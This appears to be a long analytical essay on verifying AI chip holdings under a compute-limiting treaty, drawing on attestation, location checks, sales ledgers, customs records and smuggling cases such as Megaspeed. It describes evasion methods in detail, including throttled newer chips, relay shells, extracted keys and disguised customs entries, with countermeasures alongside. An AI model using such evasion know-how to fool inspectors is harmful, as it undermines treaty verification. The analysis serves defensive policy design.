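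Inspectors may be unable to switch on a boxed server where it is stored, because a machine with eight H100s can draw around 10 kilowatts and a warehouse may have no suitable power supply. A treaty could require hosts to provide one wherever they store servers, or let inspectors escort the boxes they choose to the nearest data centre. Without such a rule, storage is the obvious place for a host to keep replicas, because a server that isn't running is easier to explain there than in a busy data hall.

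### What a benchmark establishes

A state with more resources than a smuggling ring could build a replica that switches on. It might contain one cheap computer whose software lists eight H100s when an inspector queries it. Sellers of counterfeit graphics cards have long done something similar by rewriting an old card's firmware so that it reports the name of a newer model.

So the inspectors should make the server do some work. A natural choice is the multiplication of two large tables of numbers, since that is what accelerators are for. Multiplying two tables of N rows and N columns takes about 2N³ operations. With N = 16,384, this comes to

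2 × 16,384³ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹² operations,

which an H100 at its 16-bit peak would finish in about 9 milliseconds. The inspectors fill the tables with random numbers on the day, so that the host can't have stored the answer.

They can check the answer on a laptop with a method that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. If the tables are A and B and the server's answer is C, the inspector picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. The two agree, apart from rounding, if C is correct, but differ for at least half of the possible choices of r if it is wrong. The chance that a wrong answer will pass the check with ten random columns is therefore less than one in a thousand. Each column takes about 6N² operations, or 1.6 billion, compared with the 8.8 trillion the server had to perform.

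A second test measures memory speed by having each chip read 80 gigabytes of its own memory. The table gives the shortest possible times, based on Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | One multiplication, 16-bit | Reading 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 28 ms | 39 ms |
| H20 | 59 ms | 20 ms |
| H100 | 9 ms | 24 ms |
| H200 | 9 ms | 17 ms |
| B200 | 4 ms | 10 ms |

Real programs take longer, often by a quarter or more, so the inspectorate would need to buy its own servers and measure how long the test takes on a healthy one. The inspectors should repeat the test for ten minutes or so on all eight chips at once, because a chip with poor cooling slows down as it heats up. Loading all eight also helps detect the theft of one chip from each of many servers. If the remaining seven chips share the missing one's work, the job takes a seventh longer, which careful timing should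 reveal.

An older chip is too slow to pass as an H100 in these tests, but a newer chip can pass if it is slowed down. Nvidia's ordinary management software lets an administrator cap a chip's clock speed and power, so a host could limit a B200 until its times match those of an H100, then remove the limit when the inspectors leave. The benchmark therefore gives only a lower bound on what the hardware can do, and only for the hour in which it ran.

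This is a serious gap for a treaty that limits computing capacity. Suppose the host at the example site replaces the chips in 256 of its 2,560 servers with B200s and declares them all as H100s. The server count and every benchmark would match the declaration. But a B200 does 16-bit arithmetic nearly 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the site would have about 2,600 undeclared H100-equivalents. Inspectors could catch this by looking under a few heat sinks, since a B200 looks different from an H100. They could also start the server from their own disk, which would remove any performance limit in the host's software but not one in the chip's firmware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming their identity with a cryptographic proof from the running chip.

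### Chips in another building

A server can also pass a benchmark using chips that it doesn't contain. Software that lets a program use accelerators in another machine as though they were local has existed for years. For example, the Technical University of Valencia developed rCUDA to let several machines share expensive hardware. A dishonest host could install similar software on a fake server that has a network card but no accelerators. The fake server would forward the inspector's commands to a genuine server elsewhere and return the correct answers on time.

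Inspectors who send a job once and wait ten minutes for the result would not notice from the timing that a distant server had run it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a genuine server 1,000 kilometres away adds only about 10 milliseconds to each exchange. The host doesn't need extra hardware either. If it has moved 300 servers to a secret site, those same servers can run the jobs sent to the 300 shells left in their place.

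Testing servers one at a time makes cheating even easier, because the host can use a single hidden genuine server to respond for each fake one in turn. If inspectors test the whole sample at once, the host needs as many genuine servers as there are in the sample, although they can still be anywhere.

The best remedy is for inspectors to unplug every network cable, connect their own laptop directly to the server and run the benchmark again. A shell without accelerators then has nothing to compute with, unless it has a hidden radio link, and to rule that out inspectors would also have to open the case. They can also measure the server's power draw. Eight H100s under full load draw up to 5.6 kilowatts in total, while a shell that only relays messages needs a tiny fraction of that. A host could imitate the load with an electric heater hidden inside the casing, but the heater would not help the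 shell run the benchmark once the cables were unplugged.

Unplugging a server for the quarter of an hour the test takes can also interrupt work on other servers. A large training job runs on hundreds of synchronized servers, and if one drops out, the whole job usually stops and restarts from its last saved copy. The operator will want time to move its work off the selected servers first, which is reasonable provided that an inspector watches those servers in the meantime.

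### Taking chips apart

A benchmark on an isolated server shows that suitable hardware is inside it. It can't rule out that someone has altered the chips, for example by adding circuits that hide some of their capacity during a test. To look for alterations, a laboratory can X-ray the package, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph the circuits under an electron microscope and compare them with the maker's design. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so in practice the laboratory would compare only selected areas. For the comparison, it would need either Nvidia's closely guarded design files or a chip from a source that everyone trusts.

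Laboratory testing costs much more when inspectors want to detect a smaller number of altered chips. The laboratory would need samples as large as those for chips sent to an embassy. Scher and colleagues price an H100 at about $31,000, so at the example site the tests would destroy about $1.8 million worth of chips to detect tampering with 1,024 of them, or about $109 million worth, a sixth of all the chips there, to detect tampering with 16.

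*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) also includes destructive testing of hardware in its proposals for auditing AI companies. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Destructive testing is part of the fourth and most demanding level, which Brundage and colleagues do not yet consider feasible. Their judgment applies to the level as a whole, and specialist laboratories already take individual chips apart to study how they failed or how a competitor built them. For a treaty, the number of chips is the larger obstacle. An inspectorate could reasonably destroy a few from each model and production batch to learn what a genuine chip looks like under X-ray, then X-ray a much larger sample and return those chips to the operator.

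## What chip makers' attestations can prove

Chip makers can supply the design files or genuine chips that a laboratory needs for comparison. They can also vouch for their products in three ways. In device attestation, a chip uses a secret it holds to prove which company made it. The maker's sales ledger can show that it sold certain chips to a certain buyer. The maker's staff can also visit a site and report that they saw the chips there. Inspectors can check an attestation mathematically, but they have to take the company's word for the ledger and the visit.

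### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation uses a pair of matching numbers, a secret key and a public key. A chip that holds the secret key can sign a message with it. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The process has five steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker places a secret key inside the chip.
2. The maker issues a certificate, a short file stating that the matching public key belongs to a chip of a given model and serial number, and signs it with a master key of its own.
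3. During the inspection, the inspectors send the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge, together with measurements of its firmware (the built-in software that runs it), and returns the reply.
5. The inspectors check the reply against the certificate, the certificate against the maker's public key, and the serial number against a registry of chips.

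The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise a host could record a chip's reply, send the chip abroad and play back the recording at every inspection.

A chip can sign an attestation in a moment, and thousands can do so at once, so inspectors could challenge every chip at the example site in an afternoon instead of spending three months opening the servers. Attestation would also reveal when a host has declared B200s as H100s, because each chip's certificate includes its model.

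Nvidia already offers a version of this in Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of chips. As Nvidia describes it, a program on each server collects measurements that the chip has signed and sends them to an Nvidia service. The service compares them with the values expected for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. An inspectorate would not want to depend on a company's server for this, but if it had the public key and the expected values, it could check the signatures and compare the measurements itself.

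The tool supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The example site's H100s belong to the older Hopper generation, so the tool could list them but not authenticate them. This may be a limit of the tool more than of the chip, since Avellar and Grunewald report a working H100 prototype of a location check that depends on attestation.

### What a valid reply leaves open

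A chip can sign an attestation only while it is running, so boxed spares, failed units and servers stored in a warehouse cannot respond. If 20,400 of the declared 20,480 chips respond, the inspectors know which 80 did not, but they have to check in person whether those are broken, unplugged or gone. They also need other tests for older accelerators that have no suitable key.

Stolen keys are more serious, because a valid reply proves only that whoever signed it had the key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, and a host has physical access to every chip it owns. The host could load the key onto an ordinary computer, which would then reply to challenges as if it were an H100 that is now in another country. To hide the removal of 16 chips, the host would need only their 16 keys, and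 inspectors could challenge every chip on the site without noticing.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint, which is harder for a thief to copy than a number. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests. But at a large site with 20,480 chips, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 20 wrong identifications, more than the number a treaty might require inspectors to find.

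Compromised firmware can also make a reply misleading. The lowest layer of code in a chip measures the layers above it, so an attacker who alters that lowest layer can make the chip report the expected values no matter what it is running. The maker's master key is even more useful to an attacker, because anyone who obtains it can issue certificates for chips that never existed.

Attestation also does not reveal chips that inspectors don't know to challenge. A host can connect the 20,480 chips it declared and leave another 2,000 off the network. If a registry listed every chip from the day it left the factory, inspectors would at least know which serial numbers to ask about. But the registry would have to include chips sold before it existed, and every maker would have to take part.

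Finally, a valid reply does not show where the chip is. A fake server can forward a challenge to a chip in another building, just as it can forward a benchmark, so inspectors would again have to unplug the network cables to prevent this. Between visits, they would need a way to locate the chip remotely.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation is not much use for this. Its signals often cannot penetrate the walls of a data centre, and they are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Most proposals instead time the chip's reply to a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place. If the signed reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the landmark sent its challenge, the signal has gone there and back no faster than light travels in fibre, so the chip is at most

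200 km per ms × 2 ms ÷ 2 = 200 km

away. Detours and slow equipment on the way can only mean that the chip is closer than this. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre. It could not pass for a chip in southern Malaysia if the landmark insisted on a reply within 2 milliseconds.

An unsigned technical outline, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how this would work. Most accelerators cannot communicate with a landmark directly, so the server's ordinary processor relays the messages, and the design has to prevent that processor from signing them. Several landmarks each take about 20 measurements and keep the shortest, since congestion can lengthen a delay but not shorten it. Each result gives a circle on the map, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. Because network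 faults can still cause false alarms, the outline recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

In *BFT-PoLoc*, Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) built a working service of this kind that located internet addresses to within 100 kilometres across a large fraction of the area. Their method also tolerates some dishonest landmarks.

A host can easily delay its replies, which makes the chip's position less certain. Making a chip seem closer than it is takes more effort, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed cables could do it. Internet traffic takes detours, so practical systems estimate distance from typical delays rather than from the strict limit of 200 kilometres per millisecond. If ordinary traffic in a region covers 100 kilometres per millisecond, a 10-millisecond round trip to a landmark would imply a distance of up to 500 kilometres,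 but a host with a straight private cable could be 1,000 kilometres away. Landmarks close to the declared site reduce this problem, because the system can apply the strict limit to their measurements.

The reported costs are modest. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same study, give under $1 million for the firmware alone and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The top of that range is about the price of 400 H100s.

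An accuracy of 100 kilometres is often enough for export officials, who mainly want to know which country a chip is in, but treaty inspectors need to know which building it is in. If a host moved servers to a secret hall 10 kilometres away, the round trip would lengthen by a tenth of a millisecond, which normal variation on a busy network could easily hide. Delay checks could therefore alert inspectors when hardware leaves a region, but not when it moves across town. They also can't follow a chip in transit or in storage, because it has to be powered and connected to reply.

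### Nvidia's tracking requirement and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had developed a delay-based location check, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*, which carries a Reuters report. Customers would install the software themselves. The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, which has been generally available since May 2026.

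Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional at first. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to require it of Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November the company extended the requirement to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. These firms must be able to use the tool to show US export auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia has not said when the rule takes effect, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a firm that refuses (Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar*, 2026). It also has not explained how it will establish location during an audit (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*,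 2026).

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about five times as many as the example site has. *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, in The Korea Times, reports that US firms have received approval to sell 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia's figure is only about a ninth of that number.

The tool was designed for operators who want to show where their chips are. It doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Smugglers would not install it, so a treaty could treat every registered chip that fails to reply as missing until an inspector has seen it or the owner has otherwise accounted for it.

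US law may soon require some form of chip tracking. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and that it would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion.

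An industry group that includes Nvidia argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that Nvidia itself had called software location checks "technically feasible to develop".

On 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the current requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Inventory monitoring could be much weaker than location tracking, because it need not include any independent test of where the chips are.

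### The sales ledger and the site visit

A manufacturer's sales records can be valuable evidence because the host did not write them. In late 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in servers in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte checked and announced that it had shipped those servers to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte could identify the first buyer from its records, but not how the servers got from Malaysia to China or who had moved them.

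For many chips, the buyer in Nvidia's ledger is not the operator. Avellar and Grunewald explain that some customers buy from Nvidia directly, while others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or from resellers supplied by distributors. Governments can't always see Nvidia's ledger. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that after the Shanghai discovery, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose which companies were buying its chips. A treaty would need to give inspectors access to the ledgers of server builders and distributors as well as chip makers.

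Visits by the maker's staff should fill part of this gap. Nvidia requires buyers of high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them, and to accept in-person inspections. According to Taiwanese prosecutors' documents described in AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), the threshold for a visit is more than eight servers. Eight servers with eight chips each hold 64 accelerators. Even if each counted as only one H100, that would be four times the number Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. A check designed to protect a company from large-scale smuggling can therefore miss quantities of chips that a strict treaty would require to be monitored.

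How reliable the visits are also depends on who makes them. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell, often carry out the checks.

The prosecutors' documents come from a case against a group that included a chip maker's own employee. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged the group with illegally exporting servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to China. AP reports nine defendants, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, while the headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight.

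Reports also differ on the number of servers. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) gives 130. The New York Times, which saw the indictment, gives 74 smuggled servers worth nearly $40 million. The two figures may count different things, such as servers ordered and servers delivered. The newspaper's investigation, carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, says the group used forklifts and moved the machines by sea, air and road. GZERO Media, citing the same newspaper, reports that prosecutors have accused some people who carried out site inspections of conspiring with smugglers.

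These are allegations, and Nvidia said only that it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to help resolve the matter quickly. Super Micro said that its own cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. But an inspectorate can't wait for a verdict before deciding how much weight to give a company's visit report, so it should ask who made the visit, who chose the servers and whether the visitor's pay depended on the sale.

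### How far to trust the maker

Nvidia has good reason to expose counterfeits of its products, so inspectors can probably rely on it to help identify fakes. It has less reason to look for customers who resell genuine chips. In the three months to October 2026 it earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips in China, according to Eastland, and a treaty that capped AI hardware would threaten its sales everywhere.

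The New York Times found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on compliance with export law. It also calculated that since 2022 the company has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team. In 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, on a list of firms it would not deal with. Shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips still went to Megaspeed within the next eight months.

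Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that the servers were too big to smuggle and that customers who tried would lose access to parts and repairs. He later said that Nvidia had counted all the chips belonging to Megaspeed, a company that is under US investigation and denies wrongdoing. Nvidia told The New York Times that it takes smuggling allegations seriously and is cooperating with the investigation.

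Along with the tracking requirement, Nvidia announced that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer. The officer will report to both Huang and the board, although a week earlier the company had said the officer would report to a board committee. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that the role was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive".

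A larger compliance team would improve the ledger and the visits, but it would not make the company independent. Inspectors should treat a maker's statement much as an auditor treats a letter from a client's main supplier. The statement is useful because it comes from outside the host, but inspectors should compare it with evidence that neither the maker nor the host controls.

### Keys that both sides could accept

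Attestation would become a political issue under a treaty between the United States and China. China's top cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contain backdoors that would let outsiders bypass their security. Nvidia denies this and says no one can disable its chips remotely. Its monitoring program is open source and can only read data from the chip. Chinese engineers could verify that the published program is read-only, but they could not verify the same for the firmware and circuits beneath it.

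Chinese inspectors visiting American data centres would have a different worry. Nvidia is subject to US law and holds the master key, so Washington could conceivably order it to certify fake chips while the real ones went to a secret site. American inspectors would have the same concern about Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend accelerators, which Washington has long treated as a security threat. A maker's signature is least convincing when the maker and the host answer to the same government, as they often would in a treaty between these two countries.

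Joint key management could reduce this dependence. Cryptographers can divide a master key into three shares so that signing a certificate requires any two of them. If the maker, the other government and the inspectorate each held a share, the maker could not certify a fake chip on its own. The other two would need to know that a chip was real before they signed, so they would have to send observers to the factory. Both sides could also keep a copy of a registry where anyone can add entries but nobody can delete them, so that a certificate added years after the chip's supposed manufacture would stand out.

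For chips already in use, inspectors could avoid relying on certificates from makers such as Nvidia or Huawei. On the first visit, they would isolate each server, test it, and record the public key of every chip inside. If a chip produced a valid signature on a later visit, they would know that it held the same secret key. This would take much longer than an afternoon, because someone has to test each server at least once. It also would not protect against the host extracting keys after the first visit.

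In the longer term, both sides could agree on a small security component whose design anyone can examine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a study of what hardware can do for treaty verification, mentions two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, that researchers have recommended for a related purpose. Inspectors would still have to dismantle some chips to confirm that the factory had built the published design. New hardware also takes time to spread. Ansari cites an estimate for on-chip meters that count operations, which are more ambitious than identity keys: 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

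Ansari argues that hardware for a treaty need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Under that standard, a host might still extract a key, but only by damaging the chip's packaging in a way that inspectors could recognise. Inspectors would then have to examine enough chips to find the damage. If 16 chips were damaged, they would need the same sample as for 16 missing chips, about 3,500 at the example site.

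## What customs, import and sales records can prove

A chip maker's sales ledger usually records only the first buyer. After that sale, freight forwarders, airlines, customs services, warehouses and banks keep their own records, and many of them have no stake in what the host declares. Inspectors can use these records to check whether a declared server arrived when and where the host claims. They can also search the records for servers that entered the country but are missing from the declaration.

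### One server's papers from factory to rack

Suppose that a Taiwanese manufacturer assembled one of the example site's 2,560 servers and sent it to the operator by air. The journey should leave at least these papers behind:

| Document | Who writes it | What it records | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | the buyer | model, quantity, price, delivery address | buyer and seller |
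| Commercial invoice and packing list | the seller | model, quantity, price, weight, sometimes serial numbers | buyer, seller, forwarder, customs on both sides |
| Export filing | the exporter or its freight forwarder | trade code, value, quantity, recipient, destination, any licence | the exporting government |
| Air waybill (for sea freight, a bill of lading) | the carrier or forwarder | number of packages, weight, route, sender, recipient, short description | the parties, the carrier and customs |
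| Import declaration | the importer or its customs broker | trade code, value, weight, origin, description | the importing government and, in some countries, anyone who pays a data company |
| Warehouse receipt | the warehouse | packages received, date, condition | the warehouse and its customer |
| Inventory entry | the operator | serial number, hall, rack position, date | the operator |

Few people can see the whole chain of records. In the United States, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, three government agencies can consult export filings, but the government does not publish them. A foreign inspectorate would need a treaty clause to see them. The last document, the inventory log, may not exist, because US export rules don't generally require companies to keep one. One exception is a class of pre-approved foreign data centres, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

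The buyer, the seller and the operator write most of these records, and a buyer who plans to smuggle can lie in any record he writes. The carrier usually copies the sender's description of the goods without opening a box. But an airline has good reason to record the weight correctly, because it charges by weight and needs the figure to balance the aircraft. Forty of Nvidia's eight-H100 servers, at about 130 kilograms each, weigh 5.2 tonnes before packaging, so inspectors should question a waybill that lists forty of them at three tonnes.

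One import record shows how much detail to expect. In June 2024 a Malaysian company called Speedmatrix imported $25,416,423 worth of servers by air from Los Angeles. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces the entry, obtained from ImportGenius, a company that sells trade data. The entry lists the importer and the exporter (Aivres Systems of San Jose, California), their addresses, the trade code, both airports and the forwarder's waybill number. The product description includes a server model and "H800 80G", which identifies a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China and that the United States later restricted.

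The published fields include neither a quantity nor a serial number. At $230,000 to $300,000 a server, the shipment would have contained between 85 and 110 servers, a range too wide for an inspector who has to notice three missing. The waybill number is more useful, because she can use it to ask the forwarder for the invoice and packing list, which may list the serial numbers.

### Broad codes and false descriptions

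Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that nearly every country uses and many extend with their own digits. It has no separate code for AI servers. Code 8471.50 covers processing units for computers, so it includes both a $5,000 office server and a $250,000 machine with eight H100s. The Speedmatrix servers entered Malaysia under 8471.80, a code for other computer units. An analyst who searches only one of these codes will miss hardware under the other, and searching either will return large quantities of ordinary equipment.

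Analysts can search the descriptions instead, but this finds only shipments whose senders named the chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough for some 430 H100s at Scher and colleagues' price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That range is wide because it rests on allegations, press reports and guesses about undetected cases, but 430 chips would be less than 0.2% of even the low figure. C4ADS considers its total an understatement because it counted only chips that the documents named.

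The description of goods on a customs form sometimes doesn't match the trade code or price. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan received $11 million worth of goods flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The customs document described them as "storage chassis", the frames that hold the parts of a storage server. But the trade code was 847150, which is for computing servers, as Bloomberg noted in *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, carried by The Straits Times. The unit price was $264,108, far too high for a frame but normal for a server with H100s or other Hopper chips.

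Those prices imply about 42 units. The record doesn't prove what was in the boxes, but if each unit was an eight-chip server, the shipment contained about 336 accelerators, 21 times as many as Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

Customs software could flag a mismatch like this automatically. A more careful smuggler would make the code, description and price agree, for example by declaring 42 ordinary servers at $10,000 each. The weight might still reveal the fraud, because an ordinary server weighs perhaps 30 kilograms. He could match the weight by declaring the 42 heavy servers as about 180 ordinary ones, and customs officers would then probably have to open the boxes to catch him.

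### Sales and moves that leave no customs record

Many servers change hands several times before anyone installs them. Nvidia has few large distributors, but they sell through a diffuse network of small resellers around the world, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Singaporean prosecutors allege that two companies bought 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions over about nine months (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). To trace all of these servers, an inspectorate would need the invoices for all 41 sales and for any later resales.

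A seller's records can also be wrong without the seller knowing. The Wire China describes court documents about a $55.6 million order that a buyer named Hsu placed with Lenovo for 300 circuit boards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand, and the two sides agreed to split the order into three transactions. Lenovo's records would have shown a Thai customer, and an inspector who compared them with the purchase order would have found no discrepancy.

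Many ports and airports have a free zone, where companies can unload, repack and re-export goods without formally importing them. The country's customs service may then have no import declaration, and inspectors would have to rely on the zone operator's log. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export, re-export, transship or transit high-performance US AI chips, so the rule covers chips that only pass through the country. Companies can still bring the chips in without a permit (The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026)).

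Customs records don't cover domestic production. An Ascend accelerator that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre never crosses a border, and neither does a server assembled and installed in the United States. The server's chips may have arrived from Taiwan as components, but no customs record shows which server they went into.

Tax records can fill part of this gap. Invoices held by China's State Taxation Administration show that the Chinese company Sharetronic sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices listed server models and quantities, which is more detail than most customs entries give. They did not show which chips the servers contained or where Sharetronic got the servers.

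Finally, a trade record describes one event. Totals from the US government's export filings include everything a company has received, even machines it later sold, scrapped or moved. An import declaration from 2024 is good evidence that a server arrived that year, but weak evidence that it is still there in 2026.

### Comparing the exporter's figures with the importer's

Two governments normally record the same shipment, one when it leaves and the other when it arrives. If Taiwan recorded 100 servers leaving for Malaysia and Malaysia recorded 60 arriving, the other 40 went elsewhere or were described differently in the two records. A smuggler can't easily avoid such a gap without deceiving both customs services in the same way.

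National trade totals are too coarse to verify declared compute, as figures from spring 2025 show. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) repeats a claim, first made on social media, that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of AI chips in the first four months of 2025, against $4.877 billion in all of 2024. The numbers come from the Taiwanese government, so they show what Taiwan sent to Malaysia, and only Malaysia's own figures could show whether it all arrived. The March figure covers "computer systems", a category that includes ordinary computers.

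The two countries' totals would differ even if everyone were honest. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not. Goods that leave at the end of April may arrive in May, and the two customs services may assign different codes to the same machine. A 1% difference in the April total of $2.74 billion is about $27 million, the price of 110 servers with eight H100s each, so a treaty body could not detect three missing servers from these totals.

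The inspectorate would have more success with individual shipments. If both governments supplied waybill numbers, quantities and serial numbers, a computer could match departures with arrivals and list any without a match. This would expose a server that left Taiwan for Malaysia and never arrived, but not one that was declared correctly in Malaysia and then re-exported to China as a "storage chassis". To catch that, the inspectorate would also need Malaysia's export records and would have to treat a vague description as a reason to inspect the shipment.

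### Why document checks rate poorly

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, the bottom of their three grades, because companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures. They conclude that document checks alone would probably work only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication. But the checks are not invasive and largely use powers that governments already have.

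Their procedure resembles the way certifiers of timber or palm oil trace a product back through its suppliers. An auditor picks exported chips at random and follows each through all its paperwork. She first checks whether the licence, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement agree on the parties, quantities and destinations. She then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the receiving warehouse's logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the reading.

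The proposal would apply only to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries. Once a foreign company owns the chips, an American auditor has no easy way to obtain its records, and the original seller is generally not liable for what happens next unless it knew of the buyer's plans. A treaty could remove some of these obstacles by requiring every party to give the inspectorate access to its companies' records. If serial numbers were in electronic form, the inspectorate could then check the documents for all 2,560 servers at the example site instead of a sample. But forgers would still have an advantage, because a complete set of matching documents costs far less than a convincing replica of a server.

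### Megaspeed: what the records showed and what visitors saw

Speedmatrix, the importer in the June 2024 record, belongs to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that Nvidia put on its no-sell list in 2025. Megaspeed started in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It rents out computing power, including to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. US rules generally allowed Chinese firms to rent chips abroad, so to determine whether Megaspeed had broken the law, inspectors had to find out where the hardware was.

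The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. Times reporters went to the address on the shipping records and found a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign. The address on an import record may be just the importer's registered office, so inspectors can't assume the hardware is near it.

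In September 2024 an official from the US Bureau of Industry and Security visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia to find out why it was buying so much Nvidia equipment. Three people familiar with the inspection told a newspaper that officials were concerned because some of the equipment was still in boxes. Some companies show inspectors their hardware and then ship it elsewhere. But equipment can also stay in boxes because a new data centre's power or cooling isn't ready. Officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence.

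US agents returned in June 2025 and carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed with the Singaporean police, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) summarises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

In October 2025, Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times and that its staff had "found no evidence of diversion" on a visit that week. It described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud".

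Two months later Bloomberg compared the trade records with the results of Nvidia's visits. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's summary of the Bloomberg report, *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 chips. About 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports, were therefore missing from the catalogue.

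The published figures are hard to reconcile. More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells. If the import total is right, Megaspeed had fewer than 68,000 older chips, so a catalogue of 86,000 chips must have included at least 18,000 Blackwells. Yet Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. Others may have been in separate warehouses, which Nvidia also inspected, or the two figures may come from different dates. One batch of Blackwells arrived only in November 2025, so an earlier inventory could not have included it.

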